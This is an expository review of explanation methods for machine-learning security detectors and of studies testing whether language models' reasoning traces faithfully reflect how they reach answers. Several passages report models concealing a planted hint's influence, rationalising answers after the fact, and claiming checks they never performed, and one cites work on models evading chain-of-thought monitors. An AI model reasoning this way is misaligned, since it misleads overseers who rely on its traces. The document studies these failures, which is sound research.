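Permission to send texts and the presence of a touchscreen can both get high attribution scores, and the scores alone don't show which is a sensible basis for a security verdict. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) trained a linear classifier on 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese app stores. One of its five strongest signs of a harmless app was the address `play.google.com`. To recognise this as a fault, a person has to know where the apps came from and what the classifier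 is for, since the address would be an excellent feature for sorting apps by store. Arp and colleagues therefore advise developers to define the objective first and then check whether the learned patterns fit it.

They also trained and tested the classifier with malware from Google Play. Overall accuracy fell from 99.4% to 98.0%, but the share of malware it caught fell from 96.4% to 84.6%. This supports their interpretation of the address, but malware that gets into Google Play could also be harder to spot, which may explain part of the drop.

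They began their analysis of VulDeePecker by sorting snippets by hand, before computing any attribution scores, and noticed that certain buffer sizes occurred almost only in safe code. Of the 116 buffers of size 32, for instance, 115 were in snippets labelled safe, although only 74% of all snippets had that label. They then used LRP to find the ten most important tokens in every snippet. The most frequent were a placeholder for a number, in 71% of snippets, and an opening bracket, in 61%. They concluded that the network relied on combinations of artefacts.

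This argument has a gap. VulDeePecker replaces every number with a placeholder such as `INT1` before the code reaches the network, so the network can't distinguish a buffer of 32 from one of 1,024. It therefore can't directly exploit the imbalance that the researchers found by hand. Brackets could also rank high partly because they are common in code. A simple linear model provides better evidence. It uses only which runs of up to three tokens occur and has one-eighteenth as many parameters, but it caught 96% of the vulnerable snippets, compared with 82% for VulDeePecker at the same rate of false alarms. Risse and colleagues also got high performance from a classifier that had only word counts. These results show that a classifier can do well on a dataset without analysing the code, and make it likely that a larger network does so too.

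Whether a copy overflows depends on the buffer sizes, which VulDeePecker has replaced with placeholders. It also cuts each snippet off after 50 tokens. Arp and colleagues point out that some snippets then contain too little information to decide whether there is an overflow. Any verdict on those snippets is unfinished, and the attribution scores may conceal this. In the snippet with `wmemset` and `memmove`, an analyst who sees the colours on top of the original code finds the numbers 50 and 100 highlighted, as if the network had compared them. Warnecke and colleagues warn that this interpretation is misleading, because the network never received those numbers.

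Arp and colleagues got more direct evidence from a different task, identifying programmers by their code. The files came from a competition in which many contestants pasted the same personal template into every program, whether they needed it or not. When the researchers deleted unused code from the test files, the accuracy of two published methods fell by 48%. After they retrained both methods on cleaned files, accuracy was only 6% to 7% below the original level. So the methods had relied on the templates, as attribution scores could have suggested. Attribution scores could not have suggested the other finding, that the code contained enough genuine style for the methods to learn from instead.

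### Disagreement between methods

Warnecke and colleagues compared the ten highest-scoring features from each method and found considerable differences. On VulDeePecker, every method gave a different top ten. *SoK* (Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues, 2022), a review with its own experiments, found similar differences in models for system logs, malware and manipulated images. *Hunting for Truth* (Ganz, Rall and colleagues, 2023) also notes that competing methods highlight different regions of the code.

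Methods with different baselines measure different things, so disagreement doesn't prove that any particular method is wrong. But commercial tools tend to show only one set of scores, and an analyst who sees only those scores can't tell that another method would have highlighted different features.

An attribution method that gives the same result every time can still be wrong, because a fixed calculation always repeats its result. *DeepAID* (2021), on detectors of unusual activity, confirmed that methods based on random changes vary between runs, while those that work backwards through the network are stable. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreters for GNN-Based Vulnerability Detection*, examined another kind of stability, under slight changes to the detector itself, and found that methods that rely on altered inputs were more resilient. A developer who retrains a detector every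 week might care more about this second kind.

An analyst without access to a detector's internals can train a copy on its answers and apply integrated gradients or LRP to the copy. When Warnecke and colleagues tried this with LRP, the copies shared about 70% of their top ten features with the original for Drebin+ and about 55% for Mimicus+. Query-only methods tended to agree less with LRP on the original. Even so, three to five of the copy's top ten features reflect how the copy, rather than the original, reaches its verdict.

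*Beyond Fidelity* (2024), a study of five explanation methods on four graph-based vulnerability detectors, describes cases where code statements unrelated to the flaw got high scores. The method could have misrepresented what the detector relied on, or the detector could have relied on irrelevant code. Comparing the highlighted code with the known flaw can't show which happened.

### A comparison on network alerts

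*Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification* (Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues, 2025) used alerts that the security team at Tallinn University of Technology collected over 60 days. A neural network sorted groups of alerts into "important" and "irrelevant", and made 15 mistakes on 4,000 test cases. The researchers explained 2,000 of its verdicts with LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares the activity inside the neural network with its activity on a reference input.

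To measure faithfulness, they replaced random groups of features with baseline values and checked whether groups with higher total scores caused larger changes in the output. The average correlation was 0.76 for DeepLIFT, 0.42 for LIME, 0.40 for SHAP and 0.18 for integrated gradients. Integrated gradients therefore came last, although it had done best in the 2019 removal test. Warnecke and colleagues had left DeepLIFT out because it was so closely related to integrated gradients, yet here it came first. On a second measure of faithfulness, integrated gradients came second out of four. These results make it hard to recommend any one method for security in general, and a developer would do better to test several on the detector in question.

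Kalakoti and colleagues also measured what they call reliability. Analysts from the security team named five features they considered important for judging an alert, and an explanation scored well if it ranked those features highly. On average, about 3.4 of DeepLIFT's top five features were on the analysts' list, compared with 1.7 for integrated gradients. A second version, the share of the total score that falls on the analysts' five features, is hard to use. For DeepLIFT, its mean was 0.78 but its standard deviation was 25, presumably because positive and negative scores can cancel and leave a total close to zero.

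The match with the analysts' list measures how plausible an explanation is to those analysts, although the researchers treat it as validation. If the network had relied on something else, a faithful explanation would have scored lower for showing this. One of the five features is also a label that a separate clustering algorithm had already given the alert, based on whether it looked typical or unusual. A network that relies on this label is partly repeating another program's result. An analyst may find that sensible, and the score does show the dependence, but it doesn't show whether the label was justified.

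### Dividing an answer among its sources

Many security tools that use language models look up documents and add them to the prompt. This raises the related question of whether an answer comes from the retrieved text or from what the model learned in training. In *LLM Embedding-based Attribution (LEA)*, Fayyazi, Zuzak and Yang (2025) propose a way to estimate how much each source contributes. They asked three open models, with 3 to 27 billion parameters, how an attacker could exploit each of 500 serious vulnerabilities. The question itself gave only the vulnerability's catalogue number.

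LEA uses token vectors as they are before any layer of the network has processed them. It tests whether each answer token's vector is a combination of the vectors in the question, then repeats the test with the retrieved text included. LEA attributes the token to the question if its vector is a combination in both tests, to the retrieved text if only in the second, and to internal knowledge if in neither. For one vulnerability from 2025, it attributed 61% to the retrieved text, 13% to the question and 26% to internal knowledge.

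In a space with thousands of dimensions, the vectors of a few hundred different words are nearly always independent. A word in the answer will therefore usually count as dependent only if it also occurs in the question or the retrieved text, which probably makes LEA close to a count of shared words. Methods such as circuit tracing follow influence through the model's layers, but LEA uses only the vectors that enter the first layer. Fayyazi and colleagues add some evidence of influence with a filter that drops common words and any token that the retrieved text didn't make more likely. In one answer, the text raised the probability of "exploits" from 0.001 to 0.770.

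The figure of over 95% in the abstract measures how accurately the filtered share for retrieved text shows whether the model had received the correct description of the vulnerability. In the other cases, the model had received either nothing or a general definition of a vulnerability catalogue. A cut-off at about 13% gave the right answer in 95.7% and 96.7% of test cases for the two larger models, and 92.7% for the smallest. With the three conditions equally common, always guessing "no useful text" would be right about 67% of the time. But whoever runs such a tool can usually check directly whether it retrieved anything.

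It is more dangerous when the tool retrieves a description of the wrong vulnerability. Fayyazi and colleagues tested this with entries whose numbers ended in the same digits as the correct ones, a mistake they had seen a commercial search tool make. The models mostly accepted the wrong text and built their answers on it, and the LEA shares were similar to those for correct retrieval. The shares were accurate in the sense that the answers did depend on the text, but the answers were still ungrounded as claims about the vulnerability in question. If the retrieved entry carries its own catalogue number, comparing it with the requested number would catch the error.

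The share for internal knowledge is what remains after LEA has credited the other two sources, and it doesn't distinguish remembering from inventing. When one model was asked about a flaw in a WordPress email plugin without any retrieved text, it described a flaw in VMware's server software, including the service an attacker would target and a buffer overflow as the cause. Measured against the correct description, 73% of this answer counted as internal. But a model that correctly remembered the flaw and described it in its own words could also have a high internal share, as could one that paraphrased the retrieved text. A low internal share doesn't rule out confabulation either, because a model can copy words from a document into an explanation of a verdict it reached some other way.

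The internal share is more informative when the vulnerability became public after the model's training ended. The model can't have learned the details, so any specific claim that appears in neither the question nor the retrieved text must be an inference or an invention. For the 2025 vulnerabilities, which were all too recent for the three models, the shares for useful and useless retrieval didn't overlap. In such cases, an analyst could check the answers with high internal shares first, comparing their claims with the catalogue entry because some of the unfamiliar words may only be paraphrase.

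## Experiments that change the prompt or the reasoning trace

Experimenters can test the claims a language model makes when it writes out its reasoning. Suppose a model writes that it called a function vulnerable because nothing rules out a zero value. An experimenter can add something to the prompt that pushes the model towards the opposite verdict and see whether the new reasoning trace mentions it, or delete the sentence about zero from the original trace and see whether the verdict stays the same. Researchers have run many experiments of both kinds, mostly with multiple-choice questions about science, logic and general knowledge.

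### Planting a hint

Turpin et al. (2023) introduced the hint test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They biased prompts towards one answer, for example by reordering the options in the worked examples so that the correct one was always (A). The models' answers shifted towards the favoured answer, but their reasoning didn't mention the bias.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used what has become the usual form of the test. A model first answers a multiple-choice question without any hint. It then gets the same question with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a line saying that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. Young kept only the cases in which the model's answer changed to C. A second language model then judged whether the trace acknowledged the hint as a reason for the answer. The result is a rate:

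$$\text{faithfulness rate} = \frac{\text{switches to the hinted answer that the trace attributes to the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}$$

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested six kinds of hint and found that when a model used a hint, its trace mentioned it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Both are reasoning models, which developers train to write long traces before they answer. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long trace isn't necessarily complete. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that non-reasoning models mention the hints they use less often than reasoning models do.

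Young adapted the same six kinds of hint for 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 exam questions. The five kinds that added text to the prompt caused 10,276 switches, and the traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and were only weakly related to model size. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had reported. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the judge accepted more statements as acknowledgements. Because two versions of the same test gave such different results, neither figure can be taken as the model's general level of faithfulness.

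Young also scored the traces with a second method, which accepted any trace containing certain keywords and sent the rest to a panel of three models.

| Hint | What the prompt claims | Single judge | Keywords, then panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy | A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | A tag gives this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
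| Grader | The grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unethical | Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Nearly all the traces passed the keyword test for the professor hint, but the single judge found that only about half of them openly relied on the professor's opinion. A trace can mention an opinion in passing and then present the answer as independently reasoned. Searching a trace for a suspicious phrase therefore doesn't show whether the phrase influenced the answer.

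Some switches happen by chance, because a model may answer a hard question differently the second time. Young's sixth hint, which only moved the target answer to position A, gives a rough idea of how many. The models switched to that answer 186 times in nearly 6,000 runs, compared with 650 times for the consistency hint in the same number of runs. If 186 of those 650 switches were also chance, any of their traces that left out the hint were accurate, and the share of the remaining switches whose traces mention the hint could be as high as 50%, instead of 35.5%.

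Anyone who reads only the final answer may miss the hint's influence. Young found hint-related keywords in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. Young describes this gap as suppression. A simpler explanation is that a model that has to pick one of four options doesn't usually discuss the prompt in its final answer.

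In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) ran 9,154 trials on 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Responses mentioned the hint in only 20.7% of all trials with an ordinary prompt. This figure differs from the earlier rates because it includes trials where the model ignored the hint and answered correctly, and leaving out a hint that had no effect isn't unfaithful.

Mehta then asked the models whether they had noticed a hint, and they said yes 99.4% of the time. Mehta interprets this as deliberate omission, while conceding that the question may have prompted the answer. The hint was also still in the conversation, so the models could have found it on a second reading. In another condition, Mehta told the models to report any hints. The measured reporting rate rose to 100%, but it was also 68.2% for questions that contained no hint. Mehta counted reports by searching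 for words such as "hint" and "notice", so "I notice no hints" would count as a report of one. This counting method may therefore explain most of the 68.2%.

### What an omission shows

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that these tests don't distinguish an unfaithful trace from an incomplete one. A trace compresses a computation spread across a whole network into a few sentences, so it has to leave things out. A trace that omits the hint might still describe other steps that contributed to the answer.

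Zaman and Srivastava tested this on three small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The usual hint test classified at least 80% of the traces as unfaithful. They then replaced those traces with three dots and asked for the answer again. In many settings the answer changed in more than 20% of cases, and in one it changed in 60%. In the cases where the answer changed, the trace had influenced it even though the trace didn't mention the hint.

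In a further experiment, they generated 128 traces for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of $k$ traces would mention the hint. If $n$ of the traces switch to the hinted answer and $c$ of those mention the hint, the chance is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

With the professor hint, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the hint at least once in 16 traces. Zaman and Srivastava see this as a sign of incompleteness, since extra traces wouldn't help a model that never discloses the hint. But a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its traces on every question would have an 89% chance of at least one mention in 16, and a developer usually gets a single trace. With hints in metadata or visual marks, extra traces made little difference.

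In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) measured how a model's confidence in its final answer changed as they added the trace one step at a time. In some distilled models, which learn from the traces of a stronger model, confidence in the answer suggested by a hint rose during the trace, although the trace never acknowledged the hint. In full reasoning models, that confidence was often high from the start and stayed high, even when the trace acknowledged the hint. So whether a trace discloses an important cause of the answer does not show whether the trace itself steered the answer.

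Zaman and Srivastava are right that a trace's failure to mention a hint doesn't prove that the stated reasons had no effect on the verdict. But in a well-controlled hint test, the verdict would have been different without the hint, and a reader of the trace doesn't know that. Suppose a comment in the code leads a model to construct a false argument that the code is safe, and the argument then leads it to answer "safe". The argument helped produce the verdict, but the reader can't see that the comment led to the argument.

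### A hint in a code review

The experiments above didn't use code reviews, where hints occur naturally because developers describe their own changes. Their rates may not apply to security verdicts, but their procedure could. An experimenter could give a model the TensorFlow Lite function that divides by `num_splits`, first alone and then with a description that says the change is safe because every caller rejects zero, and look for verdicts that change from "vulnerable" to "safe". With only two possible verdicts, an unsure model will often give the hinted one by chance, so each version of the prompt would need many runs.

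Unlike a planted answer key, a developer's description is also legitimate evidence, though weak. If the trace cites the description as evidence that callers reject zero, the model has taken the developer's word for it. The trace is then probably faithful, and the reader can see that the judgement is unfinished. If the trace instead presents the remainder check as what protects the division, it gives a false reason and hides the description's influence.

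A description could also make the model check less, which would be harder to notice. Cornish and Rogers (2025), in *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged a strong harmful hint in 94.6% of cases but acknowledged fewer than 2% of helpful hints. It also rechecked its answers significantly less often when given helpful hints. A model that reviews code might also look at fewer callers after reading that a change is safe. Every sentence in its trace could be true, and the missing checks would be the only sign of the description's influence. A reader could spot them by comparing the trace with one from a run without the description.

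### Contradictory answers without a hint

Planted hints may exaggerate the problem, because ordinary prompts seldom contain a false answer key. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2026) therefore looked for unfaithful reasoning without planted hints. It asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" A model that answers "no" to both has contradicted itself, unless X and Y are equal.

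In one pair of questions, the first was whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "no" in 198 of 200 runs, and in the example that Arcuschin and colleagues give, it reasoned correctly that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it answered "no" in 126 of 200 runs. This time it reasoned that "south of" has no useful meaning for places on different continents. Each argument sounds reasonable on its own, but the model used the second only when the first would have required a "yes".

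The main experiment used 4,834 such pairs, with ten answers to each question. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful if the model's accuracy was at least 50 percentage points higher on one version than on the other, and if its errors matched a general lean towards "yes" or "no" on questions of that type. They call this implicit post-hoc rationalisation, meaning that the model leans towards an answer before it reasons and then produces arguments for it. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and developers have since released several newer generations.

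| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking | 0.04% |

These rates are much lower than the hint tests might suggest, but the two can't be compared directly because a hint test counts only answers that a hint has already changed, while this experiment counts all pairs. An earlier version of the paper gave rates of 3.2% to 19.6%, which fell after the researchers removed more ambiguous questions. They estimate that about 2% of the remaining pairs are still ambiguous, so some of the lowest rates may partly reflect that ambiguity.

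Besides rationalisation, the order of the names might also affect which facts a model recalls, and the model might then reason honestly from different facts. In about half of the unfaithful pairs, the traces cited inconsistent facts without changing the type of argument, which fits this explanation. In a median of 18%, the model kept the same facts but changed its argument, which faulty recall can't explain. Arcuschin and colleagues also found signs of the lean in the models' activations before the reasoning began, but they don't claim to have established cause and effect.

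A developer could try the same check on a security model by asking whether a function is vulnerable and, in a separate conversation, whether it is safe. Two answers of "no" would contradict each other if the model had no way to say that it couldn't tell. Results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet show why that option matters. With a thinking budget of 1,024 tokens, the model failed to reach a clear answer at least once on 27.1% of the questions, often because it said it lacked information. With 64,000 tokens, this happened on only 6.5%, but slightly more pairs were unfaithful. Arcuschin and colleagues read the traces and found that the model sometimes used the extra tokens to invent reasons for a "yes" or "no" instead of admitting that it lacked information.

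The same paper describes illogical shortcuts, in which a model presents a guess as a proof. The researchers used 215 hard problems from the Putnam mathematics competition and kept only the correct answers. Language models then picked out the steps each argument depended on and flagged those that were plainly invalid but not acknowledged as such. The researchers reviewed the flagged steps by hand.

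In one problem, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to find every positive whole number $n$ for which $2a^n + 3b^n = 4c^n$ has a solution in positive whole numbers. It tried one set of values for $n = 2$, which failed. It then claimed that, "after careful examination of the constraints", no solutions exist for any $n$ of 2 or more. Its answer, $n = 1$, was correct, but the trace contained no such examination. In a new conversation, the same model judged the step invalid.

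This resembles an unfinished security verdict more closely than anything in the hint tests. A model might look at one caller and then write that it has carefully reviewed all of them. The reader can check that claim by looking for the review in the trace or the tool log. Models without special training in reasoning took these shortcuts more often, by about 17 percentage points on average. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that traces are more useful for rejecting bad outputs than for certifying good ones. That fits the Putnam case, where someone reading the trace can see that the proof is missing but can't tell whether the answer is right.

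### Cutting and editing the trace

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) kept the question the same and changed the reasoning trace. They cut traces off after each sentence and asked the model to answer immediately. If the model gives the same answer after the first sentence as after the last, it probably didn't need the rest of the trace. They also inserted a mistake into one sentence, let the model continue from there, and checked whether its answer changed.

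The results for a model with 175 billion parameters depended heavily on the task. Removing the entire trace changed fewer than 10% of the answers on easy science questions but more than 60% on algebra problems. The tasks ranked in almost the same order by how often a mistake inserted in the trace changed the answer. The trace raised the model's accuracy on algebra from 28% to 43%, but made no difference on the easiest science questions, where the model was right 96% of the time either way.

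Replacing the trace with dots didn't improve accuracy over having no trace, so the trace's benefit didn't come merely from extra computing time. Rewording the trace made little difference, so the model didn't appear to be encoding hidden information in its choice of words. These findings apply to one model from 2023, which predates models trained specifically to write long traces.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, applied a finer version of the deletion test to 16 more recent models. They measured necessity, which is how often removing a single sentence changed the answer, and sufficiency, which is how often a single sentence alone was enough to recover the answer. If a model uses its trace as a chain of dependent steps, necessity should be high and sufficiency low.

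| Model | Necessity, film reviews | Sufficiency, film reviews | Necessity, maths | Sufficiency, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

Basu and Chakraborty describe the reasoning of o4-mini as genuine and that of GPT-5.4 on film reviews as decorative. The conclusion about o4-mini is doubtful. The film-review task has only two answers, positive and negative, so random guessing would recover the right one about half the time, far more often than the sufficiency of 1.6% implies. Most likely, many of the altered runs produced no usable answer and were counted as changes. The same problem affects their claim that Kimi-K2.5 can't classify reviews without a trace, because its direct accuracy of 0% to 3% is also far worse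 than guessing.

Errors of this kind would inflate necessity, so the low figures are more reliable. But a trace can score low even if the model used it. A trace might give two independent reasons why a function is vulnerable, such as an unchecked divisor and an overflowing buffer. The model could have used both, but each would score zero for necessity because deleting either one leaves enough to support the verdict. Deleting them together would be a better test, though the number of combinations grows quickly with the length of the trace.

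A more basic difficulty is that the edit itself may change how the model works. Kang, Musker and colleagues at Brown University studied this in *Schrödinger's CoT* (2026), using GPT-OSS-20B, a small open reasoning model. They had it add three-digit numbers in steps, such as 111 + 400 = 511, then 511 + 30 = 541. They changed a digit in one step, for example from 511 to 611, and checked whether the next step used the altered number. On average, it did 39.3% of the time. Even when the model only had to copy the final sum from the trace, it copied the altered sum about half the time and gave the original one otherwise.

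When Kang and colleagues altered a step and let the model continue, it openly corrected the error in 44 of the 60 cases they read by hand. In those cases, it had evidently noticed that something was wrong rather than ignored its written steps. They then made the same alteration inside the network, at different layers. The model usually followed the altered number when the change was in the middle layers, but mostly kept its original result when the change was in earlier or later ones.

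Kang and colleagues suggest that the early layers check the text for inconsistencies and that the model switches to another method when it finds one. The model can still switch after an early alteration, but by the late layers the answer is settled. If so, a model may depend on a correct written step but stop depending on it once an experimenter introduces an error. The finding concerns short sums that the model could solve without written steps, and how far it applies to longer tasks is unknown.

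The same could easily happen with code. Suppose a trace says that a buffer holds 50 characters, and an experimenter changes this to 500. The code is still in the prompt, so the model can reread it, detect the conflict and keep its verdict, even if the original sentence helped produce that verdict. The experimenter can avoid the conflict by changing the buffer size in the code and generating a new trace. This shows whether the verdict depends on the code, but not which sentence of the trace the model relied on. Editing the trace is more informative when the verdict changes, because this shows that the text, at least in its edited form, can affect the verdict.

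### Tasks that need written steps

*When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) and *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) partly answer these doubts. If a model can't do a task without writing out steps, its trace must carry some of the real computation, because a network performs a limited number of successive operations for each token. When a calculation needs more operations than that, the model has to write intermediate results into the text and read them back.

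Lanham and colleagues' results fit this argument, since cutting the trace mattered most on algebra, where the model did badly without one. They also found that larger models relied less on their traces in most of the tasks tested. As models improve, they can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so the argument covers fewer tasks. This may be an example: GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 rarely changed their answers to school-level maths problems when a sentence was missing from their traces.

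The argument clearly doesn't apply to many security verdicts. Arp and colleagues and Risse and colleagues showed that classifiers can score well on vulnerability datasets by only counting words or short runs of tokens, without writing any reasoning steps. A language model could pick up the same cues when it first reads the code, settle on "vulnerable" and then write a page of analysis that contributes nothing to the verdict. The argument gives no reason to think that such a trace is faithful, though it doesn't imply that the trace is unfaithful.

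Other security work probably does need written steps. To find out whether an attacker can make `num_splits` zero, a model has to follow the value back through several functions and keep track of every check along the way. But it can give a verdict without completing this analysis, since a model that gets lost halfway can still answer "vulnerable" and have a fair chance of being right.

A developer can estimate how much a reasoning trace matters by running a model with and without one on vulnerable/patched pairs, which contain the same function before and after a security fix. If the model can tell the two versions apart only when it writes a trace, then writing the trace helps on that set of code. Similar accuracy with and without a trace is weaker evidence that the trace doesn't matter. On one set of logic questions, Lanham and colleagues found that the trace raised accuracy only from 42%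 to 43%, yet truncating it changed answers more often than on any other task except algebra. The trace was changing many answers, about as often for the worse as for the better.

A trace that the model needs to reach its verdict may also be incomplete. For example, a model may need its trace to calculate the size of a buffer, and may use exactly the calculation it wrote down. The trace could still omit that a reassuring comment in the code led the model to skip another code path.

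The argument becomes more useful if the developer asks for something harder to guess than a verdict. For the division by zero, the developer could ask for the full path by which a zero gets from the neural-network file to `num_splits`, and for a file that triggers the crash. A model is unlikely to produce both by luck, and the developer can run the file to check it. The model could still have memorized both from a published advisory, so the test works best on code newer than the model's training data.

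## Measurements inside the model while it reasons

Editing a reasoning trace can change how the model reaches its answer, so the result may reveal little about the original run. Researchers with access to the model's activations can use them to estimate which answer the model would give at each point in the unedited trace. They can also alter the activations and see whether the answer changes.

### Reading the answer early

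To train a probe for multiple-choice questions, researchers collect many reasoning traces, record the activations at every token, and fit a small classifier to predict which option the model finally chose. They then apply it to progressively longer opening portions of new traces. If the classifier predicts the model's final choice from the first tenth of a trace, the activations at that point already contain information about the answer, but this doesn't show that the model uses it.

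Forced answering uses the model's output instead. The researcher cuts the trace short and asks for the answer, as Lanham and colleagues did, but also records the probability of each option. Repeating this after every step gives a curve of how the answer develops.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, applied both methods to two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. Probes that read a single token did little better than guessing, because the information about the answer sits at different tokens in different traces. They therefore used attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token in the trace so far. They also asked another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether each partial trace had indicated a final answer yet.

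On MMLU-Redux, exam questions that mostly test recall, the probes and forced answering predicted the final answer with high accuracy from the start of the trace. The monitor, which had only the text, caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science questions, all three methods started with much lower accuracy and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the mismatch by comparing how fast the probe and the monitor improved over the trace. A mismatch near zero means they improved at about the same rate.

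| Model | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

A trace counts as performative if the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as though it were not. By this measure, DeepSeek-R1's traces were performative on the easy questions and hardly at all on the hard ones. GPT-OSS-120B showed the same pattern less clearly; its mismatch was about half as large on the hard questions as on the easy ones. In the DeepSeek-R1 family, probes could predict the answer earlier in the largest model than in the smaller ones. In the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the probes' accuracy rose sharply only in the second half of the trace.

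The monitor can lag behind the probe even when the trace is honest, because it had to answer "N/A" until the text pointed to an option, and a well-ordered argument often gives its conclusion last. Some of the hesitation in the traces also appears to be real. Backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost only in responses where the probe showed large shifts in the expected answer, although the results were inconsistent on whether they happened at the same time as the shifts.

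### The commitment boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, forced an answer after every sentence of traces from three open models on maths, logic and science problems. If $p_i$ is the model's confidence in its answer after sentence $i$, the commitment boundary is the sentence that raises confidence most:

$$i^* = \arg\max_i \,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

If confidence after successive sentences were 0.30, 0.35, 0.90 and 0.92, the boundary would be the third sentence. Real traces often had such a jump. In GPT-OSS-20B's traces on competition maths, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary's position depended mainly on the model. Gemma 4 26B often reached it after 13% to 23% of the trace, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43% to 68%.

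After the boundary, the models often kept questioning and rechecking their answers, but confidence stayed high. Scalena and colleagues call these later steps epiphenomenal, meaning they accompany the answer without affecting it. Before the boundary, many traces reached one or more other answers with some confidence and then dropped them, so the early reasoning helped determine the final answer.

The researchers tested the two parts by adding small errors to the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's traces on harder maths problems. With 20% of the numbers altered, the model kept its original answer in 61% of runs if the errors came before the boundary and in 95% if they came after it. With half of the numbers altered, it did so in 27% and 72% of runs. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the researchers removed the later part of the trace when they altered the early part, but kept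 the correct early part when they altered the later one. The model also still uses the later part to some extent, since altering half of the numbers there changed 28% of the answers.

A probe can also detect the boundary while the model is writing, so a developer can stop the trace there. This saved up to 55% of the tokens, with a loss of accuracy that Scalena and colleagues call minimal. For Gemma on competition maths, one of the settings with a 55% saving, the probe never fired in 25% of the traces that had a boundary, and it fired too early in 16% of traces.

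The study left out questions that the model answered correctly without a trace and questions where the trace raised the model's confidence by less than 0.5, so its results describe problems where reasoning helped. It would probably have excluded a security verdict that a model reaches from a familiar pattern in the code, and the model may settle on such a verdict before it writes the first sentence of its trace.

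### Decisions made before the first word

In many security analyses, an agent must decide whether to open another file, which resembles the choice between calling a tool and answering directly. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained probes to predict this choice in two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They measured accuracy with AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a random case with a tool call than to a random case without one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Before the models wrote any tokens, the probes scored above 0.90 for both models on the study's two benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark.

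The early signal could reflect the request rather than a decision. If none of the available tools fits, the model will probably not call one, and a probe can detect the lack of fit even if the model hasn't decided anything. To test for a causal effect, Esakkiraja and colleagues took the model's average activations in cases where it later called a tool and subtracted its average activations in cases where it didn't. They then steered the model by adding or subtracting multiples of this difference while it ran. The table gives the share of choices that changed at the strongest setting, with 100 cases in each cell.

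| Model and benchmark | Tool call prevented | Tool call induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Esakkiraja and colleagues report an effect of 7% to 79%, depending on the model and benchmark. A direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none of the choices, so the effect was specific to the direction they found.

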